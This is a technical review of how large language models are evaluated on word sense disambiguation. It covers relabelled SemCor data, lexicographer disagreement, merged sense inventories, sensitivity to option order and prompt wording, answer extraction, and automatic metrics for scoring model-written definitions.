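The gains came from less common senses. The systems retrained on GPT-5.5's labels improved by 11.7 to 17.6 points on items where WordNet's first sense was wrong, but lost 0.5 to 3.3 points where it was right. BEM gained 23 points on 42D, the set of rare senses. The original SemCor annotators seem to have chosen the first sense too often. It accounted for 73.7% of their labels, compared with 68.1% of GPT-5.5's.

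No lexicographer checked the new SemCor labels, so the 21% is not an error rate. Some of the improvement may also come from consistency. If a model always uses the same label for two nearly identical senses, a system trained on its labels has a clearer pattern to learn, even if neither label is more correct.

Updating the design of the older systems helped about as much as updating their training labels. The team built a modern version of BEM, called Glite LENS, which scored 80.8% on the original test when trained on the old SemCor labels and 83.6% when trained on labels from GPT-5.5. Glite LENS costs about $0.13 per million items to run, so a company can pay for a large model to label the training data once and then use a far cheaper system.

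### Senses that experts cannot separate

Correcting labels helps only if a correct label exists. On the 363 reviewed items, all three lexicographers chose the same WordNet sense just 35.5% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among three or more people, was 0.537. These items were unusually difficult, so the figure is weak evidence of agreement on the whole test. But the reviewers were professionals, and on words with eight or more senses they were unanimous only 27% of the time.

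Many of their disagreements were over distinctions that the text could not settle. One item was "says" in "says Ray White", which follows a quotation. WordNet has separate senses for uttering something aloud, expressing it in words and declaring it as an opinion. Two reviewers accepted the first two senses, both noting that White might have written the words rather than spoken them. The third chose the opinion sense.

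Philippov and colleagues then merged similar senses using four coarser inventories and rescored the reviewers' and models' existing choices. Glite's own inventory groups senses into concepts for learners. The other three are public. CSI is a coarse sense inventory from academic researchers, WordNet's supersenses are 45 broad categories, and WordNet Domains sorts senses by subject field. Model accuracy in the table is the average for GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude on the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test.

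| Inventory | Average senses per word | Experts' Fleiss' kappa | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, unmerged | 5.50 | 0.537 | 66.3% |
| Glite | 3.34 | 0.740 | 87.0% |
| CSI | 4.40 | 0.645 | 78.3% |
| WordNet supersenses | 2.86 | 0.683 | 80.7% |
| WordNet Domains | 2.74 | 0.575 | 81.2% |

Both agreement and accuracy rose under all four. Part of the rise is automatic, since merging senses can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. To measure this part, the team merged senses at random 1,000 times, into groups matching Glite's in number and size. Random merging added between 9 and 10 points to model accuracy on average, while Glite's groups added between 19 and 22. So nearly half the gain would have come from almost any merging of that size, and the rest came from joining senses that people and models confuse.

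The company's own inventory gives the largest gains, which calls for some caution. Philippov and colleagues attribute these gains to the inventory's resemblance to ordinary dictionaries. Its groupings matched the consensus of five professional dictionaries 76.5% of the time, against 72.9% for CSI. The public inventories support the same general conclusion, but with smaller gains.

Merging also changes how models compare with experts. With WordNet's full set of senses, the average kappa between a model and a lexicographer was 0.549, significantly below the 0.600 between two lexicographers. With Glite's groups, the figures were 0.812 and 0.805 respectively, and the difference was not significant under any of the four inventories. The comparison is slightly biased against the models because it excludes items on which no two lexicographers agreed.

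### Merging senses or keeping the disagreement

Lexicographers doubted fine sense divisions long before language models existed. Kilgarriff (1997), in *I don't believe in word senses*, called senses "very slippery entities" and argued that people group real uses of a word into senses for a particular purpose. On this view, a learner's dictionary and a translation program may need to divide the same word differently, and neither division is the true one. Hanks, who had written and edited definitions for more than 30 years, raised similar doubts in *Do Word Meanings Exist?* and observed that there is little point in trying to disambiguate senses if they do not exist.

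In *A Perspective on Word Sense Disambiguation Methods and Their Evaluation* (1997), Resnik and Yarowsky wanted to keep the task but change its scoring and sense inventories. In a longer 1999 version, they studied inventories based on translation and ways of measuring the distance between senses. With such a measure, a test can penalise a model less for confusing two kinds of open land than for mistaking a farmer's field for a battlefield. Merging senses is a cruder version of the same idea, in which a model loses either a full point or nothing for confusing two senses.

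Merging senses can also hide real mistakes. Glite's inventory puts both senses of "negotiation" in one group, so the error that all three models made on that item disappears from the merged score. Whether this is a loss depends on what the benchmark is for. The distinction may not matter to a language learner, but it could matter to someone testing whether a model reads a phrase as carefully as an expert does.

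Other researchers think disagreement between annotators should be published and modelled, not removed as noise. In lexEN's review, for example, three lexicographers considered the word "fundamental" in a sentence about a tumour that led to "some fundamental insights" into cancer. One took it to mean far-reaching, another chose "concerned with basic principles", and the third selected both, commenting that both fitted perfectly. Their disagreement reflected something true about the sentence, but the item was dropped from the test because it had no majority sense.

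Philippov and colleagues gave each item a single label because a ranking needs definite answers, but they also released every reviewer's choices and comments. Other researchers can use these to give a model credit for either reading of "fundamental". But three opinions per item are too few to estimate how a wider group of readers would split.

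## Experiments that change the options, their order or the wording

If lexicographers disagree about where one sense of a word ends and the next begins, a model that has to infer the boundary may lose points even when it interprets the sentences correctly. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving six open models the same Word-in-Context questions with and without a list of candidate senses.

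### Adding a list of senses

The six models were a large and a small version of each of Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek. The coarse test has 2,798 sentence pairs for 20 nouns with clearly distinct senses, such as a financial bank and a river bank. The team built the fine test from WordNet's example phrases, and it has 1,185 pairs for 924 nouns and verbs. In one pair, "room for improvement" and "room to pass", the meanings of "room" are labelled as different. In about half the pairs in each test, the shared word has the same meaning both times. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models.

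| Test | List of senses? | Answer only | Written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | No | 74.9% | 78.5% |
| Coarse | Yes | 81.0% | 84.9% |
| Fine | No | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| Fine | Yes | 71.9% | 71.4% |

The list raised the average by 4 to 6.5 points in every row. Reasoning helped only on the coarse test. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model asked to explain itself focuses on small differences between the two sentences and treats them as differences in meaning.

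When Mistral-7B reasoned first, the list lowered its coarse score from 73.0% to 61.5% and its fine score from 63.7% to 59.9%, whereas the other five models gained an average of 10 points on the coarse test. Mistral-7B used the same list well enough when it chose a sense for one sentence at a time, so the combined task was probably too difficult for it.

The coarse averages also give each noun equal weight, although "java" has 824 pairs and "digit" has 10, so one answer about "digit" moves a model's average by half a point. That is too little to explain the overall gain, but it makes small differences between models unreliable.

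### What a list adds besides boundaries

The team thinks the list helps by showing a model how finely to divide a word's meanings. The results fit this explanation, because the main effect of the list was that models less often separated uses that the labels group together. With reasoning, the list raised the share of matching pairs that the models recognised from 66.4% to 73.8%, but the share of non-matching pairs only from 93.5% to 95.4%.

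But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the improvement to granularity alone, because a list also provides information about meaning. For example, it can supply the machine sense of "crane" when a model fails to retrieve it. The list also changes the procedure, since a reasoning model picks a candidate for each sentence instead of describing each use in its own words.

Some evidence from Swedish suggests that the content of a list matters. *How Well Do Large Language Models Disambiguate Swedish Words?* (Johansson, 2024) compared several ways of presenting the possible senses, and most models did best with human-written definitions rather than sets of related words. Both kinds of prompt distinguish the same senses, so the number of options can't explain the difference. But a definition also marks the boundary of a sense more clearly than a few related words do, so this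 comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of meaning from that of granularity either. A cleaner test would state the boundary without explaining the senses, for example by telling the model to treat every kind of organised group as one meaning of "club".

With the list and reasoning, the six models averaged 92.7% when choosing the sense of a word in one sentence but 84.9% when comparing two. Much of this gap could come from having to identify two senses instead of one, since two independent choices that are each right 92.7% of the time are both right only about 86% of the time. The gap is therefore weak evidence for Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the comparison adds difficulty of its own. When the models chose the two senses separately and a program compared them, the average rose to 89.1%, but Mistral-7B accounted for most of that gain. The other five improved by about one point,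 so for them the comparison seems to add little difficulty once they have the list.

### Reviewing the errors

Human annotators then examined a sample of the wrong answers from runs with written reasoning. They labelled each sentence pair themselves before reading and judging the model's response.

| Annotators' judgement | Coarse errors | Fine errors |
|---|---|---|
| The model was right | 39 | 76 |
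| It misread the word in at least one sentence | 54 | 19 |
| It understood both uses but gave the wrong final answer | 21 | 33 |
| Other or undecided | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 140 |

On the fine test, the annotators agreed with the model on 54% of the answers marked wrong. If the same share held for all errors, crediting those answers would raise the average fine score from roughly 70% to roughly 85%. This estimate is generous because nobody reviewed the answers that matched the labels, and some may have been wrong. One person also judged most of the sample, and the models' explanations may have swayed the annotators. Errors on the coarse test were more often real mistakes, and 54 of 120 involved a misread word.

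On the coarse test, the annotators marked 32 responses as drawing too fine a distinction and none as drawing too coarse a one. On the fine test, they marked 31 as too fine and 14 as too coarse. These counts are a little hard to interpret because the annotators were supposed to answer this question only when the final answer was wrong, yet the counts add up to more than the number of wrong answers. The zero is also partly a result of the sampling, since most errors on the coarse test were on pairs with matching meanings, where a model can only err by dividing the senses too finely.

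### Shuffling the definitions

Changing the order of the options does not change what they mean, so ideally it would not affect the score. Meconi and colleagues tested this on their 16 models by shuffling the glosses in the revised WordNet test.

| Model | WordNet order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.9 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3 | 70.4 |
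| Phi-3.5-mini | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.3 | 40.4 |

The published average fell from 76.5 to 74.7 after shuffling, but the individual scores produce these averages only if the smallest Llama is left out. With all 16 models, the average fell from 75.2 to 72.6. For comparison, adding the sentences before and after the target sentence hardly changed the average.

Meconi and colleagues attribute the small Llama's drop in score to a bias towards early options. That is plausible, but WordNet generally lists common senses first, so shuffling also removes a useful clue to frequency. Shuffling will lower the score of a model that defaults to the first option when uncertain, but also of one that has learned WordNet's ordering and uses it sensibly. Reversing the list and stating this in the prompt would help distinguish the two, because a model that uses the ordering could do so just as well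 in reverse. The team ran each experiment once, so differences of about a point may be partly noise.

The larger models changed less, and current models may change even less. But GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 on SenseBench by so little that an effect half the size of GPT-4o's could reverse their order if it applied to only one of them.

### Twenty ways to ask the same question

Meconi and colleagues also wrote 20 prompt templates and tested them with six models on the 455 items of SemEval-2007. Some templates were plain instructions and others were questions. A few included instructions to think of synonyms first or to rule out the wrong definitions. Averaged over the six models, the best template scored 63.9 and the two worst scored 58.6.

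This average understates how much the wording affected individual models' scores, because different models did best with different templates. GPT-4o's scores varied by 5.3 points, DeepSeek-V3's by 6.4 and the smallest Llama's by 21.3, and the mean range was about nine points. Some of this variation is chance, since the highest and lowest of 20 scores on a small test will differ somewhat even if the wording has no effect.

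The choice of template can also change the ranking. GPT-4o came first, at 72.1, with the template the team used in its main experiments. With a template that included an instruction to exclude incorrect definitions first, GPT-4o fell to 66.8, behind DeepSeek-V3 at 68.1 and the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at 67.3. Templates that required an intermediate step generally led to poor scores, perhaps because they also required the model to output only the final definition, so it could not write the step down.

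Even capitalization can affect a model's score. *RoDEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for word sense disambiguation, presents the same items in ordinary text, lower case, capitals and title case, and with most punctuation removed. On SemEval-2007, GPT-4o scored 70.2 with ordinary text and 65.3 with capitals. The researchers conclude that models generally do best with ordinary text, which resembles their training data. But on SemEval-2015, GPT-4o scored lowest with ordinary text, at 81.2, and capitals tied for the highest score, at 83.5.

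### Giving credit only for stable answers

RoDEval's main contribution is a stricter way of scoring. Zhang and colleagues object to giving a model credit for an answer that depends on where the correct option happens to be. They therefore repeat each question with the correct option confined to the first position, then to the first two, three and four positions. Their "disambiguation scope" is the share of words on which a model reaches a chosen accuracy in every arrangement:

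scope = words that reach the threshold in every arrangement ÷ all words tested

At the strictest threshold, a model must be right about every occurrence of a word in every arrangement. The table compares scores at this threshold with ordinary F1 on the five standard competitions.

| Model | F1 | Scope, 50% threshold | Scope, 100% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
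| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The strict score reverses the order of the top three. It also shows a much larger gap between the two sizes of Llama 3.1 than F1 does.

But a drop from F1 to strict scope is not a direct measure of sensitivity to order. Suppose every word occurred twice and a model got 71% of the items right at random, with order making no difference. It would be right about both occurrences of only about half the words, since 0.71 × 0.71 is 0.50. DeepSeek-V3's strict score of 0.58 is no lower than that, so its fall from 0.71 is weak evidence that order affected it. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B gives 0.35, well above its actual 0.19. For the small model, unstable answers are the likelier explanation. (Real words vary in how often they occur, so this is only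 a rough comparison.)

The arrangements also never place the correct option later than fourth, although some verbs have dozens of senses. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the models favoured the first two options, so order might do the most harm in the later positions, which they did not test.

The strict score measures whether a model gives the right answer consistently for the few uses of a word in the test. The paper interprets it as the share of words whose senses a model has fully mastered, and reports that the best model "completely disambiguates" only 58.2% of ambiguous words. The data can't support that interpretation, because the words on which DeepSeek-V3 was most accurate averaged 6.18 candidate senses but only 1.87 occurrences. Two occurrences can test at most two senses, so a model could get full credit for a word while knowing nothing about the other four.

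### Robustness and reliability

RoDEval also scores robustness, as 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across prompt formats and option arrangements. Llama 2 7B scores 0.883 and GPT-4o scores 0.975, which correspond to standard deviations of about 12 and 2.5 percentage points. Both scores make the models look robust, although 12 points is a large variation. The scale exaggerates robustness because accuracy can only vary between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5 and the score can't fall below 0.5. Because the score measures only how much accuracy varies, a model that was always wrong would get the maximum score of 1.

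For reliability, the researchers first ask a model whether it can determine what a word means in a given context. They then calculate its accuracy on the items where it answered yes:

reliability = items answered yes and chosen correctly ÷ items answered yes

This could be useful, but a model that always answers yes gets a reliability equal to its ordinary accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B came close, answering yes to 99.1% of the SemEval-2013 items, and its reliability was 79.3% against an accuracy of 78.8%. The measure is more informative when a model sometimes declines. DeepSeek-V3 answered yes to 55.4% of the SemEval-2007 items and got 74.6% of those right. Its overall accuracy of 66.4% implies that it got only 56% of the rest right, so its confidence was somewhat informative.

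Zhang and colleagues write that even GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 have a nearly 30% chance of "lying". A model that says yes when asked if it is confident and then answers wrongly is overconfident, but nothing in the experiment suggests deception. The instructions for the confidence question also include the sentence "Your answer is likely to be incorrect", which may push a model towards answering no.

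Some of the published figures are also inconsistent with the definition. On SemEval-2015, Llama 3.1 70B has an accuracy of 78.0% and a yes rate of 96.3%. Even if it was right about every item it declined, it must have been right about at least 77.1% of the others, but the published reliability is 64.0%. The figures for the other four models on that test have the same problem. Perhaps the researchers calculated the quantities from different runs or sets of items, but the SemEval-2015 reliability scores are not usable as published.

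### Finding the answer in the reply

All these experiments rely on a program to identify which option a model chose. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) studied how often such programs get this wrong. They ran eight models with one to eight billion parameters on general exam questions and had people read 1,000 of the replies.

They compared three methods. The first searches the reply for patterns such as "The answer is C". The second skips the reply and takes the letter that the model rates most probable as its first word. The third uses xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. The table shows each method's agreement with the human readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, for three kinds of prompt.

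| Method | Fixed answer format | No format required | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| First-word probability | 0.94 | 0.75 | not applicable |
| xFinder, 8-billion-parameter version | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Second human reader | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The method used to extract answers can determine whether reasoning appears to help. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of questions from 57 school and professional subjects, the models averaged 57.7% with a fixed format and 57.6% with reasoning when answers were extracted by pattern search. With xFinder, the averages were 58.0% and 60.3%. Pattern search found no answer in 8.2% of the reasoned replies, and those were counted as wrong.

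xFinder has a different weakness. One model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then gave its answer as "B. Africa". Human readers treated such a reply as invalid, but xFinder usually accepted one of the answers. On 1,000 replies that the team had altered so that the conclusion contradicted the reasoning, the larger xFinder flagged only 1.9%.

Word-sense tests are probably less exposed to these problems, because most of them require a fixed format. Meconi and colleagues also checked their method of matching copied glosses against one that doesn't need a written answer. For ten small models, they calculated how predictable each candidate gloss was under the model and took the most predictable as its choice. Seven of the ten scores changed by less than half a point. The largest change was 3.1 points, for the smallest Llama model.

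But a fixed format can also create errors. Molfese and colleagues describe replies in which a model names the right option but gives another option's letter. This could partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B did much worse in SenseBench, where it had to give a number, than when it copied out a gloss.

### Answering without the question

A model may also find the right option without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. On MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with ten options per question, it reached 41% on questions it had not trained on, where chance is 10%. On the older MMLU, which has four options, it reached 39%, where chance is 25%.

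This can happen when the wrong options differ consistently from the right ones. For example, a test writer may make the right answer more detailed, or write three wrong answers so similar that the right one stands out. Options written by language models seem to make this problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong answers for MMLU questions. On a separate imitation of MMLU, where a model wrote both the questions and the options, the classifier's score rose to 61%.

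These figures show that the shortcut exists, but as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, a model given both the question and the options may not use it. Without special training, Qwen3-4B reached only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

The exam results don't apply directly to sense lists, because every option in a WordNet list is a real sense of the word, written by lexicographers. The "battlefield" gloss of "field", for example, is right for some sentences and wrong for others, so a classifier can't learn to recognise it as a fake. The same word normally comes with the same list, so a program that never sees the sentence can do no better than always pick the sense that is most often right.

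The most-frequent-sense baseline is therefore the nearest equivalent to a choice-only score. It scores 61.6% on SenseBench's items, compared with 41% for the MMLU-Pro classifier, so in that respect sense lists are more open to guessing than the exams. But researchers have reported this baseline for decades, and they can remove its advantage by selecting items with rare senses, as in 42D, where a program that always chose WordNet's first sense would score zero.

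Shuffling doesn't fully remove the advantage. A model may have learned in training that "field" usually means a piece of land, and it can pick that gloss wherever it appears in the list. GPT-4o's loss of only one point after shuffling is therefore consistent with both using the context and preferring common senses. Scores on rare senses are better evidence that a model uses the context. The exam findings apply more directly to ambiguity tests whose makers wrote the wrong options themselves, since those options can differ in style from the right answer.

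### Repairing multiple choice or replacing it

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that multiple choice needs reform because it tests only part of what a model knows, is poorly suited to subjective questions and doesn't resemble the way people use models. They would prefer more tests in which a model writes and explains its answer. The objection about use is serious for word senses, because someone who asks for a translation of "He poured a shot of whiskey" doesn't supply four glosses of "shot" to choose from.

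Chandak and colleagues go further and want to replace multiple choice with written answers, marked by answer matching, provided the question is specific enough to have one correct answer without the options. Many exam questions meet this condition, but word-sense questions often don't, because "What does 'club' mean here?" can be answered with "an organisation", "a sports club" or something in between. The results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that this vagueness lowers models' scores. In a sense test, the list of options makes marking easy and also sets how precise the answer has to be.

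Lists of fixed choices are worth keeping for some purposes. A company that tags text with the senses in its own dictionary needs to know how well a model chooses among those senses. Fixed choices also let researchers correct a label and rescore old answers without reinterpreting them, as the lexEN team did.

Balepur and colleagues also want to keep the format, but with repairs from educational testing, such as rules for writing good questions, statistical methods for finding harder ones and scoring that discourages guessing. *BenchMarker* (2026) provides some evidence on which repairs matter most. It checked multiple-choice benchmarks for several kinds of flaw and compared the scores of ten models on flawed and sound questions. Models did better on questions that had leaked onto the internet and worse on those that broke at least two rules of good question writing. The paper describes the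 writing errors as the most urgent to fix, because they are common and lower scores the most.

For sense lists, the scoring repair needs some adjustment. The usual penalty in school exams deducts 1/(n − 1) of a point for a wrong answer to a question with n options, so that random guessing earns nothing on average. But a program that always picks the first sense isn't guessing at random. If every item had five options, a first-sense program with 61.6% accuracy would still earn 52% after the penalty. It would make more sense to measure accuracy from the first-sense baseline, much as kappa measures agreement from chance:

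adjusted score = (accuracy − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

On SenseBench, this would give GPT-5.5 about 89% instead of 95.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, with an accuracy of 58.8%, would get about −7%.

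## Definitions and translations scored by automatic comparison

Scoring model-written definitions with reference metrics takes the least effort, but a wrong definition can score higher than a correct one.

### ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the word "research", whose gold definition is "Systematic investigation to establish facts". Most readers would accept a model's definition that began "The systematic investigation into and study of materials and sources" and continued "in order to establish facts and reach a conclusion".

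ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, ignoring any other words in between. Its recall is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference, and its precision is the same length divided by the length of the answer. The F-score combines the two:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words in order ÷ (words in answer + words in reference)

The model's definition has 19 words and contains all five words of the gold definition in order. Recall is 5/5 and precision is 5/19, so the F-score is 10/24, or 0.42. (Zhang and colleagues give it 0.36 on a related word-matching measure.) An invented definition that is plainly wrong, "systematic investigation to conceal facts", shares four of its five words with the gold definition, so it scores 8/10, or 0.80. The correct definition scores lower because its 14 extra words reduce the F-score more than the one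 wrong word that reverses the meaning.

BLEU comes from machine translation. It calculates what share of the answer's single words, two-word sequences, three-word sequences and four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A penalty lowers the result if the answer is shorter than the reference:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

For the 19-word definition, the shares are 5/19, 3/18, 1/17 and 0/16. Their product is zero because the last share is zero. The wrong definition also scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference either. Many programs replace the zeros with small numbers, a step called smoothing, but a five-word gloss contains only two four-word sequences, so BLEU has very few sequences to compare.

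BERTScore gives credit for different wording. A language model called BERT converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. The program matches each word in the answer with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. It then matches each word in the reference with the most similar word in the answer to get recall, and combines the two into an F-score. An answer that uses "inquiry" where the reference has "investigation" can get most of the credit for that word. But "conceal" may also get much of the credit for "establish", because words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar numbers even when their meanings are opposed.

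### The same models on two tasks

*Exploring the Word Sense Disambiguation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Basile, Siciliani and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to compare these scores with ordinary accuracy. It builds two tasks from one corpus in English, Italian, Spanish, French and German. In one task, the model writes a brief definition of a word in a sentence, such as "art" in a remark about the art of change-ringing. In the other, it chooses from a numbered list of meanings and replies with a number. The English test has 6,757 definition items and 6,605 selection items. The models had no training for either task.

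| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.226 | 0.864 | 55.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.115 | 0.831 | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.212 | 0.865 | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.244 | 0.865 | 75.2% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.167 | 0.846 | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.239 | 0.867 | 75.3% |

The largest Llama chose the right meaning 19 points more often than the smallest, but their BERTScores differed by only 0.003. The large model may also write better definitions, with BERTScore not measuring the difference. Or the small model may define words nearly as well as the large one and have trouble mainly with choosing from a numbered list.

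There is some evidence that the list causes difficulty. The same small Llama also did much worse on SenseBench, where it had to give a number, than in the test by Meconi and colleagues, where it copied out a gloss, so part of the 19-point gap may come from the answer format.

But the rest of the table suggests that the text scores depend heavily on style. Qwen2 selected meanings almost as well as the largest Llama, yet both of its text scores are lower than the smallest Llama's. The three Llama models, which presumably phrase definitions alike, have similar ROUGE-L scores despite their very different accuracies. In French and German, the smallest Llama beats the largest on both text metrics, although its selection accuracy is 21 points lower in French and 17 points lower in German. It is unlikely to define words in those languages better than a model 50 times its size.

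Basile and colleagues also trained the small Llama on both tasks. With 10,000 training examples per language for each task, its English scores were 0.458 for ROUGE-L and 77.9% for selection accuracy. With the full training set, ROUGE-L rose to 0.739 but accuracy only to 80.7%. Every example of a given sense has the same gloss, so the model could learn to reproduce the dictionary's wording, and a reader might well have found the earlier definitions just as good. In German, more training raised both text scores while accuracy fell from 90.4% to 87.4%, a difference of only seven answers out of 230.

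The 86.5 that made the small Llama look better than GPT-4o in the older published scores came from another version of the model, whose training data also included machine-translated glosses. That figure includes words with only one sense. On ambiguous English words alone, this version scored 82.2%.

Both explanations could be true, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Having people grade the definitions would help, as would comparing the results item by item. If a model's definitions score no higher on the items where it selects the right meaning than on the others, the metric is probably missing the difference. Basile and colleagues have published the models' outputs, so other researchers could check.

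### When people read the definitions

A smaller study in other languages did include human readers. In *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models*, Fedorova, Kutuzov and colleagues (2025) trained models to define senses that words had gained over time. They trained the Russian models on data from a shared task, either alone or with added definitions derived from Wiktionary. They then checked 32 definitions from each version for fluency problems, such as repetition or wrong dictionary labels, and adequacy problems, such as describing the wrong sense or being too broad. BLEU and BERTScore run from 0 to 100 in this table.

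| Model and training data | BLEU | BERTScore | Fluency problems | Adequacy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-101, task data | 6.7 | 68.0 | 91% | 41% |
| Aya-101, with Wiktionary | 6.4 | 68.2 | 44% | 38% |
| mT0, task data | 6.5 | 66.3 | 88% | 50% |
| mT0, with Wiktionary | 6.0 | 67.0 | 56% | 44% |
| Tower, task data | 4.0 | 65.2 | 19% | 41% |
| Tower, with Wiktionary | 7.2 | 69.0 | 53% | 50% |

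For Aya-101 and mT0, the versions with more problems had higher BLEU scores. Fedorova and colleagues attribute this to labels such as "colloquial", which are common in the Russian reference definitions. Models trained only on the task data produced these labels far too often, and the matches raised BLEU even when the definition gave the wrong sense.

The researchers conclude that BERTScore is the more reliable metric for Russian, but a higher BERTScore did not always mean better definitions. It favoured the better versions of Aya-101 and mT0. For Tower, BERTScore rose by nearly four points, the largest change in the table, while adequacy and fluency problems both became more common. Adequacy problems rose by only three definitions out of 32, but fluency problems rose from six to 17.

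### A score that rewards uncommon words

Zhang and colleagues had five models define the words in the five standard English test sets and compared several metrics. The table shows their results on SemEval-2007 and how often each model chose the right sense from a list.

| Model | Selection accuracy | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Their definition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.3% | 0.084 | 0.0138 | 0.484 |
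| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 0.143 | 0.0110 | 0.562 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.3% | 0.193 | 0.0128 | 0.621 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 0.214 | 0.0126 | 0.649 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4% | 0.214 | 0.0128 | 0.651 |

BLEU ranks the weakest model, Llama 2 7B, first on four of the five test sets and second on the fifth. All the BLEU scores are below 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ranking depends on tiny differences and may partly reflect how the program treated missing four-word matches. ROUGE-L ranks the models much more sensibly. Its average over a whole test can evidently separate very weak models from strong ones, even though its scores for single definitions are unreliable.

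The researchers object that all the usual metrics underrate good definitions by comparing them with a single reference. Their own score starts from a measure of meaning and adds a bonus for vocabulary:

score = similarity + weight × richness

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the definition and the gold gloss, after a small language model has converted each whole text into a list of numbers. Richness depends on how common the definition's content words are:

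richness = sum over content words of (1 − word's frequency ÷ highest frequency)

Both frequencies are counts across all the definitions that models generated. A word that appears in very few of them adds almost 1, and the most common word adds 0. The weight controls how much this matters:

weight = (1 − similarity) × similarity²

The weight is zero when similarity is 0 or 1 and peaks at about 0.15 when similarity is two thirds, so neither a completely unrelated definition nor a perfect match gets a bonus.

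The printed richness formula sums over the words without dividing by their number, so longer definitions get larger bonuses. Suppose a definition has a similarity of 0.6 and ten content words that each add 0.9. Its weight is 0.144 and its richness is 9, which gives a bonus of 1.30 and a total of 1.90. If richness were an average, the bonus would be 0.13 and the total 0.73. The published averages are all below 0.7, which seems to fit averaging better than summing, but the paper doesn't list the similarities separately, so readers can't tell from these results which version the program used.

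If richness is an average, the bonus would probably change little. A few words are very common in definitions and most are much rarer, so nearly every definition would have a richness close to 1, and the score would rank definitions almost exactly as plain similarity does. If richness is a sum, the bonus would reward length, which is a poor way to judge a definition.

Neither version rewards choosing the right sense. In the whiskey sentence, "a hypodermic injection of vaccine" defines "shot" incorrectly in uncommon words, while "a small strong drink" defines it correctly in common ones. Learners' dictionaries use common words on purpose. The weight limits the bonus for definitions far from the gloss, but it relies on a similarity measure that may confuse related meanings. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their score with human judgements of the definitions, so there is no direct evidence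 that the bonus makes the score more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to write definitions. A version of Llama 2 trained this way scored 0.600, against 0.484 for the original, but when asked to choose from a list it ignored the options and wrote a definition all 455 times. A similar version of Llama 3 gave an option number only 77 times and was right on 34 of them, or 44%. The original Llama 3 was right on 51% of the whole test. They infer that training on definitions damaged the model's ability to disambiguate. The evidence is thin because the difference amounts to about five answers and the 77 items may have been harder than average. The experiment does show that these models had become much worse at following other instructions.

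### SemBench

Comparing a definition with two references avoids some of these problems. *SemBench* (Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to SenseBench, uses this method to generate tests automatically from a dictionary. It needs only the dictionary's definitions and a sentence encoder, a program that converts text into numbers representing its meaning.

Suppose the chosen word is "shot" and the chosen sense is a small drink of spirits. In the default version, the model first reads that definition and writes an example sentence, perhaps "She ordered a shot at the bar." In a new prompt, it sees only the example and has to define "shot". The encoder then compares the new definition with the original one and with a distractor, the definition of another sense of "shot", such as an injection. The answer is correct if it is closer to the original:

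similarity(new definition, original) > similarity(new definition, distractor)

Random guessing would be right half the time. A simpler version skips the first step and starts from an example in the dictionary.

This way of scoring has an advantage over a single similarity score. Long definitions or unusual vocabulary will probably lower the similarity to both references, so the comparison between them may not change. But a definition can be wrong and still be closer to the target than to the one distractor. Zubillaga and colleagues also used only one encoder, and they acknowledge that it may miss subtle differences between senses.

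The researchers tested 12 open models on 1,000 words in English, Spanish and Basque. In English, scores on the default version ranged from 67.0% for Llama 2 7B to 93.9% for Qwen3 32B. They could also make the test harder by choosing the distractor most similar to the target. Qwen3 32B scored 96.9% with the easiest distractors and 91.3% with the hardest, while Llama 2 fell from 75.5% to 60.8%.

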